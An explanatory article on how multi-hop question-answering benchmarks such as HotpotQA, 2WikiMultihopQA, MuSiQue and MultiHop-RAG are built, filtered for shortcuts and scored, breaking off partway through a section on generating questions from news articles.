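# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks with evidence in several documents: how they are built, checked and read

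## What a multi-hop question is and how a benchmark scores the answer

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that depend on facts from more than one document. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with known answers, and researchers use a system's score to judge whether it can find and combine the facts. The best-known benchmarks date from 2017 to 2024, most draw on Wikipedia, and developers still test late-2026 models on them. How much a score shows depends on whether the questions need several documents and whether the system's answers came from those documents, and neither is safe to assume.

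*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives this example from the benchmark of the same name: "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" One passage identifies the first president as Sam Nujoma. The question then becomes "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", and a different passage gives the answer, Hifikepunye Pohamba, who took office in 2005.

Each of those two steps is a hop, meaning that it depends on a fact in a document. Nujoma is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one document to the next and that the question does not name. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term with the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where Thom Yorke is the bridge. The two Namibia passages are the gold evidence, the passages that the benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer. The solver gets them mixed in with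 18 distractors, passages that do not support the answer.

To make the distractors hard to rule out, Trivedi and colleagues joined the one-hop questions into a single search query, removed the intermediate answers, and kept passages that the search returned. For the Namibia question, a search without Nujoma's name would tend to return passages about other presidents and successions.

Gold evidence is only what the benchmark's makers listed, and other passages may also lead to the answer. A full biography of Nujoma would probably name his successor. A passage that describes Pohamba as Namibia's second president gives the answer without mentioning Nujoma. So the question takes one or two hops, depending on the set of passages.

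Researchers also disagree about how to count hops. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts one hop for each text a solver needs, regardless of how many inferences follow. By that count, a question about the age gap between two people has two hops, even though the solver must also subtract. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that the meaning of "text" varies too, since some researchers count a move between two sections of one long document as a hop.

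### The shapes of question

The Namibia question is a chain, in which the answer to one step feeds the next. Chains can be longer, as in a four-hop MuSiQue question about when Napoleon occupied a city described only as the place of death of the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court. The solver has to identify Marie Antoinette, then her mother, Maria Theresa, then Vienna, before looking up the date, 1805. Chains can also branch. Another question is about when the restaurant behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country that contains Horndean. The solver has to look up "McDonald's" and "England" separately and needs both for the last step.

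A comparison question requires comparing two facts, as in "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" Neither band's page helps to find the other's, and the main reasoning step is the final comparison.

An intersection question describes one entity by several conditions. To answer "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", a solver could list the former Pirates and the people with that nickname, then find Dave Parker on both lists. This is the most common type of question in FRAMES, a benchmark from *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), where about 36% of the questions combine several constraints.

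Some questions combine these shapes. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes a type called bridge-comparison, such as "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" The solver needs four passages to find the two directors and their birth dates, and must then compare the dates.

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and found 42 chains, 27 comparisons and 15 intersections. Six used a bridge entity to infer a property of something else, and two needed extra facts. The remaining eight needed only one paragraph or had no answer.

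The shape of a question affects how hard the evidence is to find. A comparison question usually names both subjects, so a search on the question's own words can find both documents. A chain leaves out the name that the solver most needs. When Yang and colleagues had their system search Wikipedia instead of giving it ten paragraphs per question, its score on bridge questions fell by about half, while its score on comparison questions fell by less than a tenth.

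### Where the text comes from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers questions from a corpus, a large collection of documents it can search. A retriever selects passages from the corpus, and a reader, which is a language model, answers from those passages.

Tang and Yang (2024) describe a typical setup in *MultiHop-RAG*. They cut each document into chunks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding model turns each chunk and the question into lists of numbers, and the retriever returns the K chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. The reader then gets the question and those chunks.

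Mavi and colleagues put the division of labor into a formula. For a question q and a set of texts C, the system computes

f(q, C) = h(q, g(q, C))

where g picks out the texts that together entail the answer, at least two of them, and h reads the answer off. If C contains no such texts, the right output is "no answer". The formula is tidy, but a chain question strains it, because nobody can search for "Sam Nujoma" before reading the passage that names him. Many systems therefore alternate between searching and reading. On FRAMES, one keyword search that fetched four articles gave Krishna and colleagues an accuracy of 0.47, and a pipeline with several rounds of search reached 0.66.

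Benchmark makers supply the text in three ways:

- Passages with the question. Each HotpotQA question, in the version with distractors, comes with ten paragraphs, two of them gold. 2WikiMultihopQA also uses ten, and MuSiQue uses twenty. The gold evidence is always there, so this setting mostly tests reading.
- A pooled corpus. All the questions share one collection, and the system has to search it. MultiHop-RAG has a pool of 609 news articles. A shared pool also makes it easy to include null queries, questions that the corpus cannot answer and for which the right response is to say so. Tang and Yang wrote 301 of them.
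- All of Wikipedia, or the web. In HotpotQA's "full wiki" version the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

The same questions can be used in different settings, and scores change with the setting, so a HotpotQA score means little unless you know what text the system had. *Toryx Stratum* (Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero, 2026), a company paper about the company's own system, tested current models on HotpotQA with about 35 passages per question, always including the gold evidence. These scores cannot be compared with the original ten-paragraph scores or with scores from open search.

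Six benchmarks recur in this literature. The oldest is WikiHop, which Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel built in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017).

- 2017: WikiHop, multiple-choice questions about one property of a thing, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai.
- 2018: HotpotQA, about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
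- 2020: 2WikiMultihopQA, about 193,000 questions that software generated from templates.
- 2021: MuSiQue, about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, made by joining simpler questions.
- 2024: MultiHop-RAG, 2,556 questions that GPT-4 wrote about news articles.
- 2024: FRAMES, 824 questions by human annotators, each needing between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles.

### Scoring the answer

WikiHop is multiple-choice, so scoring it only requires counting correct answers. Most of the other benchmarks expect a short free-text answer and use two measures from *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about single paragraphs. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

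Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. For the Namibia question, "Hifikepunye Pohamba" scores 1 and "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" scores 0. A system that matches on three questions out of four has an EM of 75%.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, and recall R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced. Then

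F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the gold answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba", the answer "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. "Pohamba" alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A system that stopped after one hop and answered "Sam Nujoma" scores 0.

The two measures can differ widely. In the tests by Sánchez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.0 EM and 74.5 F1 on the same 300 MuSiQue questions. The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the company's own system beat xAI's Grok 4.6 on EM, 86.3 to 82.0, but trailed it slightly on F1, 89.7 to 90.8. Part of the EM lead came from phrasing answers the way the benchmark does.

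Both measures compare strings, so they can reject correct answers and give credit to wrong ones. Mavi and colleagues note that "U.S." gets no credit when the accepted answer is "United States". Meanwhile, a date with the right day and month but the wrong year gets an F1 of 0.67. Extra words also lower F1 sharply. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 against "Sweden". It would score 0.50 if "The" were dropped, as the SQuAD rules require. In the same paper, changing only the answering prompt raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 on a benchmark of long conversations.

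Neither score measures how a system reached its answer. HotpotQA tries to measure this by also asking each system for its supporting facts, the sentences it relied on. The benchmark multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and computes a joint F1 from the products. Suppose a system answers perfectly and lists four sentences, including the only two correct ones. Joint precision is then 1 × 0.5, joint recall is 1 × 1, and joint F1 is 0.67. Yang and colleagues' baseline model had an F1 of 59.0 for answers and 66.6 for supporting facts, but a joint F1 of only 41.4, so it often got one right without the other.

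### Scoring the search

Three further measures apply to the retriever alone, and all of them look at where the gold passages land in its ranked list. Hit@K, in its usual sense, is 1 if at least one gold passage is among the top K. Recall@K is the fraction of the gold passages among the top K. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first gold passage, and its average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Here they are for two invented two-hop questions:

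| | Gold passages at ranks | Hit@5 | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2 and 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question B | 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

With the top five passages, a reader can answer B but is missing half of the evidence for A. Hit@5 is the same for both questions, and reciprocal rank is higher for A, even though A has the missing passage. Both measures suit searches where one good document is enough. For multi-hop questions, recall@K is more useful, and a count of the questions for which the retriever found all the gold passages is better still. Sánchez and colleagues report that their system selected all the gold passages for 245 of 300 MuSiQue questions.

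Papers use metric names inconsistently. Tang and Yang define Hit@K as the fraction of the evidence in the top K, which most others call recall@K. Their best retriever scored 0.75 at K = 10, so a quarter of the needed evidence was missing from the top ten chunks. A reader who assumed the usual definition of Hit@K would misread that score.

### Grading by a language model

Many researchers now give a language model the question, the accepted answer and the system's answer, and ask it whether the system was right, so wording matters much less. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with EM and F1 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and two other datasets, using human verdicts on 1,288 answers as the reference. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of three grading models.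 Qwen did worse on some answer types, such as job titles. One model's HotpotQA answers scored 7.1 under EM and 89.0 when a grading model judged them.

Switching from F1 to a grading model seems to change comparisons between systems or conditions less than it changes the scores. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 as grader gave consistently higher scores than F1, but the conditions ranked in the same order. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the performance gaps measured by F1 and by a grading model correlated at 0.94 to 0.96.

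*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) gives evidence against relying on such a grader. Its grader marked refusals to answer as correct between 11% and 65% of the time, depending on the system, which rewards a system for retrieving nothing. Twenty gradings of the same 50 outputs gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38. At that sample size, a difference of a few points between two systems could easily be grader noise, and I would want to see repeat gradings before believing it was real.

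Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by restricting the answers. Every answer in *OMHBench* (2025), a multi-hop benchmark that mixes text with other media, is a positive whole number, and exact match, human graders and several grading models gave identical scores on 600 sampled outputs. Tang and Yang likewise kept their answers to "yes", "no", a name, or a word such as "before". But short answers from a small set are easy to guess. Krishna and colleagues excluded yes/no questions for that reason, since a coin flip gets half of them right, and used a grading model instead. It agreed with human graders 96% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (which discounts chance agreement) of 0.889.

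## Building questions from Wikipedia

A multi-hop benchmark needs thousands of questions that each depend on at least two documents, and most pairs of documents are unsuitable. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all take their text from Wikipedia but use different methods to get around this problem. Yang and colleagues paid people to write HotpotQA's questions about linked paragraphs, Ho and colleagues generated 2WikiMultihopQA's from a database, and Trivedi and colleagues made MuSiQue's by joining existing one-hop questions into longer ones. All three remain in wide use. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of how speech-recognition errors spread through RAG systems, draws 1,000 questions from each and describes MuSiQue as reputedly the hardest.

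The danger with any of these methods is a shortcut, meaning a route to the right answer that skips one of the intended hops.

### HotpotQA: crowd workers write from linked paragraphs

Yang and colleagues first tried showing crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but this worked badly because most sets contain nothing worth connecting. They then used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find pairs that were already connected. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the text around the link often states a relation between the two, and the link identifies exactly which person or place is being mentioned.

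HotpotQA was built using a directed graph of the links in every opening paragraph of an October 2017 copy of the English Wikipedia. An edge (a, b) means that the opening paragraph of article a links to article b. For the question "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a would be the band's article and b Thom Yorke's. The reader has to identify Yorke from a, then find his date of birth in b.

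Some articles make poor choices for b, the linked article. Many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and crowd workers struggle to ask sensible multi-hop questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. The team therefore sampled pairs from each of 591 categories of popular pages, checked by hand whether each pair allowed a multi-hop question, and kept the categories where pairs usually did.

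Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw both paragraphs of a pair, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. One pair combined a paragraph about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun, with one about another band, Mother Love Bone. The worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. The Mother Love Bone paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the album paragraph names him as Malfunkshun's singer. The worker marked five of the pair's eight sentences as supporting facts.

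The paper presents this question as a model case, but a reader can answer it with fair confidence from the album paragraph alone. That paragraph mentions that Malfunkshun's singer was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990, so it already links a dead member of Mother Love Bone to his former band. The worker had instructions to write a question that needed both paragraphs, but no step in the procedure tested whether each question did.

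About a quarter of the time, Yang and colleagues asked workers for a comparison question instead. They collected 42 lists of similar things from Wikipedia, such as the world's highest mountains, and showed workers two entries from the same list. They required some of the comparisons to be yes/no questions, which can make both articles necessary. A reader who has seen only Iron Maiden's article can answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the UK, but needs both articles to answer whether the two bands come from the same country.

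HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote 112,779 usable questions, but some needed only one paragraph to answer. The most prolific workers had written more than 70% of the data, so the researchers read three to ten questions by each of them. If an overwhelming share needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into a separate set of easy training questions, 18,089 in all. They then trained a question-answering model on part of what remained and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until it had attempted every question. It answered 60% correctly with high confidence, and those became training questions too. The development and test sets, which are used to score systems, come only from the other, harder 40%.

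Sorting workers instead of questions saves effort, but it lets some bad questions through. In a hand-classified sample of 100 questions from the development and test sets, six still needed only one paragraph.

For the version with distractors, the team ran a keyword search over Wikipedia with the question as the query and combined eight of the resulting paragraphs with the two gold ones. These eight share words with the question but may not contain a rival answer. A reader who knows only that the answer is a dead singer's former band may find just one such band in the ten paragraphs. The full-wiki version has its own 7,405 test questions, because each question in the other test set comes with ten paragraphs that include the gold ones.

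HotpotQA's human-written questions are more varied than a database could have produced. The answers are also fairly clear. When at least three other workers answered each of 1,000 questions, the original answers scored an F1 of 91.4 against the new ones. But every question comes from a pair of paragraphs, so few need more than two hops. The supporting sentences show which text matters but not the reasoning steps, so the data doesn't record, for example, that "Andrew Wood" is the intermediate answer.

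### 2WikiMultihopQA: templates over a database

To record the reasoning steps behind each question, Ho and colleagues started from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln). If the object of one triple is the subject of another, the two form a chain that software can turn into a question.

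The procedure for a chain question starts from a random entity, follows one relation to a second entity, and follows another relation from there to a third, which becomes the answer. For example, it can go from the film *La La Land* to its distributor, Summit Entertainment, and then to that company's founder, Bernd Eichinger. A template turns this chain into a question about who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. The procedure allows 13 relations for the first step, such as director, father or producer, and 22 for the second, such as place of birth or employer, with 799 handwritten templates to cover the combinations.

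The facts come from Wikidata, but solvers read Wikipedia, so the software also checks the text. The paragraph about e must mention e₁, and the paragraph about e₁ must mention e₂. The paragraph about e must not mention e₂, or a reader could find the answer without the second paragraph. If Wikidata lists two possible values for the first step, such as two directors of one film, the question is dropped as ambiguous.

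Some questions hide the middle step behind a single word. Here the authors used logical rules such as

father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c)

which says that if b is the father of a, and c is the father of b, then c is a's paternal grandfather. They took candidate rules from a program that mines them from databases, checked them by hand, and kept 28. One such question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The first paragraph names his father, the 6th Earl, and the second names the father's father, the 5th Earl.

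This wording is better than "the father of the father of" because it doesn't reveal that there is an intermediate person. But a reader who knows that titles pass from father to son could subtract two and guess the 5th Earl without reading either paragraph.

The checks also ruled out some plausible rules. A person's place of birth and the country it is in should give their nationality, but most Wikipedia biographies state the nationality near the start, so the second document would be unnecessary. A question about someone's grandchild may have several right answers. The dataset uses only relations with a single value in Wikidata, which is why 7,478 of the 192,606 questions, about 4%, depend on these rules. Of the rest, 86,979 are ordinary chains, 57,989 are comparisons and 40,160 combine the two.

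For the comparison questions, Ho and colleagues extracted templates from 17,456 HotpotQA questions by replacing the names with labels. They discarded any template that could produce a question needing only one paragraph. They also chose distractors more carefully than in HotpotQA, keeping only search results about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs.

Each question comes with its triples, which show the intended path, and the benchmark also asks systems to produce the triples themselves. On 100 test questions, the baseline model scored an F1 of 58.5 for its answers and 16.7 for its triples, while graduate students averaged 82.3 and 75.6. The model was far better at answering than at stating the facts behind the answer. Some of the points lost by both the model and the students may, according to the benchmark's paper, come from Wikidata listing an entity under one name and the annotator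 using another.

In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) reused the recorded paths to build a new task, in which a system gets the first and last entity of a chain and has to recover what connects them. They made the questions from 6,785 chains in 2WikiMultihopQA and 2,066 in MuSiQue, taking the bridge entities directly from the released data. HotpotQA does not list its intermediate answers, so they could not have reused it in the same way.

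The first of two main objections to the method concerns accuracy. The software checks that a name appears in a paragraph, but cannot tell whether the paragraph states the relation. For example, Wikidata correctly records that Rakel Dink's spouse was Hrant Dink. Her Wikipedia paragraph describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, so the question could pass the check even though that sentence doesn't say they were married. Despite extra rules to catch such cases, a manual check of 100 training questions still found eight mismatches.

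The second objection is that template questions are predictable. A model designed for single-hop questions solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, or 80%, when the data was rotated so that the model was never tested on questions it had trained on. All of the solved questions were put in the training set, and the development and test sets were built from the rest. This makes the test harder but also skews it. The baseline model matched the accepted answer on only 26.5% of the comparison questions in the test set. Most of these offer two options, such as yes or no, so a coin flip would get about half right. The filter most likely removed the questions on which the patterns a typical model learns lead to the right answer and left those on which they lead to the wrong one. A low score on such a set therefore partly measures how closely a system resembles the filtering model.

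### Why skipping hops can pay

Trivedi and colleagues started from the incentives. Suppose a model answers any single step correctly with probability p, and that its successes on different steps are independent. It then answers a question of k hops by the intended route with probability at most

p^k

since it also has to work out what the steps are. With p = 0.9, that gives 0.81 for two hops, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four.

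Now suppose the same model can answer the last step without knowing any of the earlier answers, with probability r. This probability does not depend on the number of hops. If r is 0.7, the shortcut does worse than the full chain on two-hop and three-hop questions but better on four-hop questions. Training favors whichever route gives more right answers, so on the longest questions, which are supposed to be the hardest, it pushes the model toward ignoring the chain.

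Shortcuts also inflate the scores of models that do follow the chain. Suppose a model can tell when it has failed a step and then falls back on the shortcut. With the same numbers, if the shortcut still works 70% of the time in those cases, the model answers 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90 of the four-hop questions correctly. This matches its accuracy on a single step, so four-hop questions would look no harder than one-hop questions.

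Benchmark makers therefore want r < p^k, which gets harder to achieve as questions get longer. A model with p = 0.8 completes a four-hop chain only 41% of the time, so a shortcut could fail more often than it works and still do better. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A model that knows a subject well will tend to get all of the steps on it right, so the chain succeeds more often than p^k suggests, but longer questions still make the condition harder to meet.

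### The MuSiQue condition

To make shortcuts rare, Trivedi and colleagues wrote down a test that a question has to pass. They treat a question Q as a graph G, in which each step qᵢ is a one-hop question with the answer aᵢ, and an arrow runs from qⱼ to qᵢ when qᵢ depends on the answer aⱼ. M is a strong question-answering model and C is the set of passages supplied with the question. The MuSiQue condition has two parts:

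∀ (qⱼ, qᵢ) ∈ edges(G): M(qᵢ without aⱼ; C) ≠ aᵢ

∀ qᵢ ∈ nodes(G): M(qᵢ; ∅) ≠ aᵢ

The first condition is that if you blank out the earlier answer in a later step, the model can no longer answer that step from the passages. The second is that the model cannot answer any step without passages.

For the Namibia question, the second step with its bridge entity blanked out is "Who succeeded ____?" If the passages describe several presidents and their successors, the model has no way to choose between them, and the first line holds. The second line requires that the model cannot answer from memory who Namibia's first president was, or who succeeded Sam Nujoma. That was plausible for the models of 2021 but is much less so for current ones, many of which can answer such questions without the passages.

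One HotpotQA question can be answered without completing its first step. The question is about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended route is to find that Kurt Vonnegut wrote that book, then look up the satirical novel he is best known for. That would be *Slaughterhouse-Five*, which Dartmouth's page on Vonnegut calls his most famous work. With the author's name blanked out, the second step is to find which satirical novel somebody is best known for. The passages supplied with the question mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer from that description alone.

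Trivedi and colleagues compare this with a similar question that passes. Its passages mention several people who are each best known for a novel, so a solver has to identify the right author before choosing a novel.

The problem thus lies partly in the passages. If they included a paragraph about another author best known for a satirical novel, the answer to the Vonnegut question would be less obvious.

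### Joining one-hop questions

MuSiQue is built from a large pool of one-hop questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD. Each question comes with its answer and the paragraph that contains the answer.

The team cleaned the one-hop questions before combining them because errors compound. If 5% of one-hop questions are faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions will contain at least one faulty step. They trained five models on the pool and removed every question for which none of the models produced even one correct word, assuming these were mostly annotation errors. This must also have removed some sound but very hard questions. They also dropped questions whose answer does not appear in the paragraph, along with paragraphs shorter than 20 words or longer than 300.

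Next they looked for pairs of questions that could be combined into a two-hop question. The answer to the first had to be a named entity mentioned in the second, the answer to the second could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to come from different paragraphs. Because two people or towns can share a name, the team also required that a tagging program assign both mentions the same type, that a Wikipedia search for each return the same top result, and that a model trained to link names to Wikipedia articles choose the same article for both. Human workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs as mismatched.

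The filter for disconnected pairs applies the MuSiQue condition, with Longformer, a language model for long texts, as M. The team trained two copies on part of the data and ran them on questions they had not seen. They tested the first question of each pair without any passage and kept it only if the models' average F1 was below 0.5. For the second question, they blanked out the bridge entity and gave the models the gold paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models did not always pick out the right paragraph.

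About three quarters of the first questions passed the filter, but only 26.5% of the second questions did. A model could often answer the second question in a natural-looking pair without the first, which suggests that the problem is common when nobody filters for it.

The filter is looser than the condition. It tests only the first question of each pair without passages, on the grounds that the other test already removes many of the second questions. A question can also pass even if the models answered it well without the bridge entity, as long as they did not reliably identify the paragraph the answer came from. The thresholds were chosen by reading samples of the predictions, and the paper acknowledges that stricter ones would have given a smaller dataset.

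The surviving pairs form longer questions of six shapes. In the table, an arrow means that a step needs the answer to the previous step, and a plus sign joins steps that a solver can do separately.

| Hops | Shape | What the solver has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 → 2 | first president of Namibia → his successor |
| 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | where Billy Giles died (Belfast) → its part of the UK (Northern Ireland) → the currency there |
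| 3 | (1 + 2) → 3 | the company behind "McDonaldization" + the country containing Horndean → its first opening there |
| 4 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | who brought Louis XVI style to court → her mother → the city where she died → when Napoleon occupied it |
| 4 | (1 + 2) → 3 → 4 | Aruba's continent + the country of Prazeres (Portugal) → Portugal's colony there (Brazil) → the number of Germans in Brazil |
| 4 | ((1 → 2) + 3) → 4 | what Philipsburg is the capital of → its region (the Caribbean) + who captured Malakoff (the French) → when they came there |

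Bänziger and colleagues counted 2,066 chains among the 2,417 questions in the validation set. The other 351 questions branch. Of the 24,814 questions in the whole dataset, 68% have two hops, 24% have three and 8% have four.

To keep the questions varied, the team let each bridge entity appear in at most 25 questions and each one-hop question in at most 100. This reuse can still leak answers from the training set into the test set. If "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is part of both a training question and a test question, a model can memorize "Pohamba" and answer that step without reading the passages. The team therefore allowed no overlap between the training set and the development and test sets, counting two questions as overlapping if they share a one-hop question, a one-hop answer, or a supporting paragraph.

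MuSiQue's distractors are gold paragraphs from other one-hop questions, so they look like evidence. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA take theirs from Wikipedia at large, so the gold paragraphs can differ from the rest in style or subject, and a model can learn to spot them. When MuSiQue's distractors were instead drawn from all of Wikipedia, a model that was not given the question still identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4. With MuSiQue's own distractors, its F1 was 0.

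At this stage, each question is only a list of steps, some of which the released data records as an entity and a relation label instead of a sentence. Crowd workers turned each list into one question. They first checked whether the linked names referred to the same thing, then wrote a question that used every step and had the same answer as the last step. The team tried out 100 workers and kept 17, paid them 25 to 60 cents per question depending on the number of hops, and spent about $11,000 in all.

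Human rewriting makes MuSiQue's questions readable but not natural. Few people would want to know how many Germans live in a former colony that they can describe only through Aruba's continent and a place in Portugal. This matters little for testing whether a system can follow a chain, but it makes MuSiQue a weaker guide to how a system would handle users' questions, where the missing link is usually something the user does not know.

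### Unanswerable twins

The steps so far produce MuSiQue-Ans, in which every question can be answered from its passages. MuSiQue-Full adds a second version of each question, with the same wording but a set of passages that cannot answer it. To make this version, the team picks one step of the question at random and assembles twenty passages that don't contain the answer to that step. For the Namibia question, they could leave out every passage that mentions Nujoma, which would break the chain in the middle even if Pohamba's name still appeared.

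A system has to say whether the passages are sufficient and, if they are, give the answer. If it misjudges sufficiency for either of a question's two versions, it gets zero for both. Otherwise, it gets the F1 of its answer to the answerable version.

This penalizes shortcuts. Someone who answers "Pohamba" because he is the only successor in the passages would give the same answer whether or not the first hop is possible, and would score nothing. A model that could read only one paragraph scored 35.7 on MuSiQue-Ans and 2.3 on MuSiQue-Full, while the best model fell from 52.3 to 34.8. One author also judged 50 of the items by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so about one label in ten may be wrong or debatable. Because a single misjudgment scores nothing, such errors noticeably lower the score a perfect system could get.

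### How much harder MuSiQue was in 2021

To compare the benchmarks, Trivedi and colleagues trained the same types of model on 20,000 questions from each and had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each. They also built three crippled models, which could not do the intended reasoning, so any success would come from shortcuts. These were the answer F1 scores:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue-Ans |
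|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best full model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

People beat the best model by about 28 points on MuSiQue, roughly three times the gap on HotpotQA. (The text of the paper gives gaps of 27 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 5 on 2WikiMultihopQA.) The model that reads one paragraph scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the other two benchmarks. On HotpotQA it came within about 10 points of the best full model, so a system that cannot combine two paragraphs can reach most of that model's score.

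On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model given no question got an answer F1 of 50.1 and identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. Only two or four of the ten paragraphs belong together, so a model can apparently learn what a gold set looks like and often what kind of detail the question will be about.

The dataset was also rebuilt without individual steps to measure the effect of each, with a language model writing the questions. Without the filter for disconnected pairs, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2, close to its result on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the filter accounts for nearly all of the 30-point drop. Without the step that limits train-test overlap, the one-paragraph model reached 85.1, and even the model that saw no question reached 69.5. An ordinary random split would therefore have ruined the benchmark, however good the questions were.

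MuSiQue's difficulty is not limited to transformers. A question survived the filtering because Longformer, a transformer, failed on part of it, and the main models in the comparison were also transformers. The MuSiQue paper therefore also reports results for an older type of neural network that had played no role in the filtering. That network scored 51.0 on HotpotQA, 52.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.6 on MuSiQue.

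The scores by number of hops also fit the argument about incentives. The best model on the validation set broke each question into steps and answered them in order. It scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If we treat F1 as a rough success rate, the two-hop score implies p ≈ 0.76 per hop, and p^k then predicts about 44 for three hops and 33 for four, close to the actual scores. A second model, which read everything at once and answered directly, scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. One would expect this from a model that mostly skips the chain, though there are other possible explanations, such as longer questions having different kinds of answers.

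These results date from 2021, and the filter was never complete. The MuSiQue paper reports that when the filter was run again on the finished validation set, with models trained on MuSiQue itself, 79.0% of the second questions passed, so the other fifth would have been excluded. The condition also holds only for a particular model M, and a stronger model may fill in a blank that Longformer could not, or remember the answer. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed single pieces of gold evidence from questions in all three benchmarks, and current models still answered correctly most of the questions they had got right before.

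## Building questions from news articles with a language model

Writing questions by hand is slow, and templates can only cover relations recorded in a database. For MultiHop-RAG, Tang and Yang had GPT-4 write questions from news articles. They avoided Wikipedia because most language models were trained on it, so a correct answer may come from memory instead of the retrieved text. Recent news is also closer to the private documents that companies want to search, which public models were not trained on.

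### From article to question

The procedure has five steps: collecting articles, extracting evidence, rewriting the evidence as claims, writing questions, and checking them.

Tang and Yang used mediastack, a news data service, to download English-language articles from 26 September to 26 December 2023, and kept those of at least 1,024 tokens. The dates fall after the knowledge cutoffs of ChatGPT and LLaMA (the dates when their training text ends), though newer models have later cutoffs. A trained classifier then picked out sentences that state facts or opinions to use as evidence. Tang and Yang kept an article only if its evidence seemed to share keywords with another article's, because a question needs something to connect its documents.

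Two of these sentences are about the US Federal Reserve. *Fortune* reports that a housing boom had gone on for years by the time the Fed had to raise interest rates sharply to fight inflation. *The Sydney Morning Herald* reports that the Fed insists it will base its next decisions on incoming economic data, and that late reports could complicate this.

Sentences like these often depend on the text around them. The *Herald* sentence, for example, mentions "such reports" without naming them. GPT-4 received each sentence with its context and rewrote it as a self-contained claim. Tang and Yang checked the claims against the evidence with UniEval, an automatic tool for evaluating generated text. GPT-4 also labeled each claim with its main entity and topic. It gave both of these claims the entity "Federal Reserve" but different topics.

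Claims that share an entity or a topic form groups of two to four, and GPT-4 generates a question from each group. From the Fed claims, it generated a question about whether the *Fortune* article suggests that the Fed's rate hikes respond to past conditions, such as booming home prices, while the *Herald* article indicates that future decisions will depend on incoming data. The answer is "yes".

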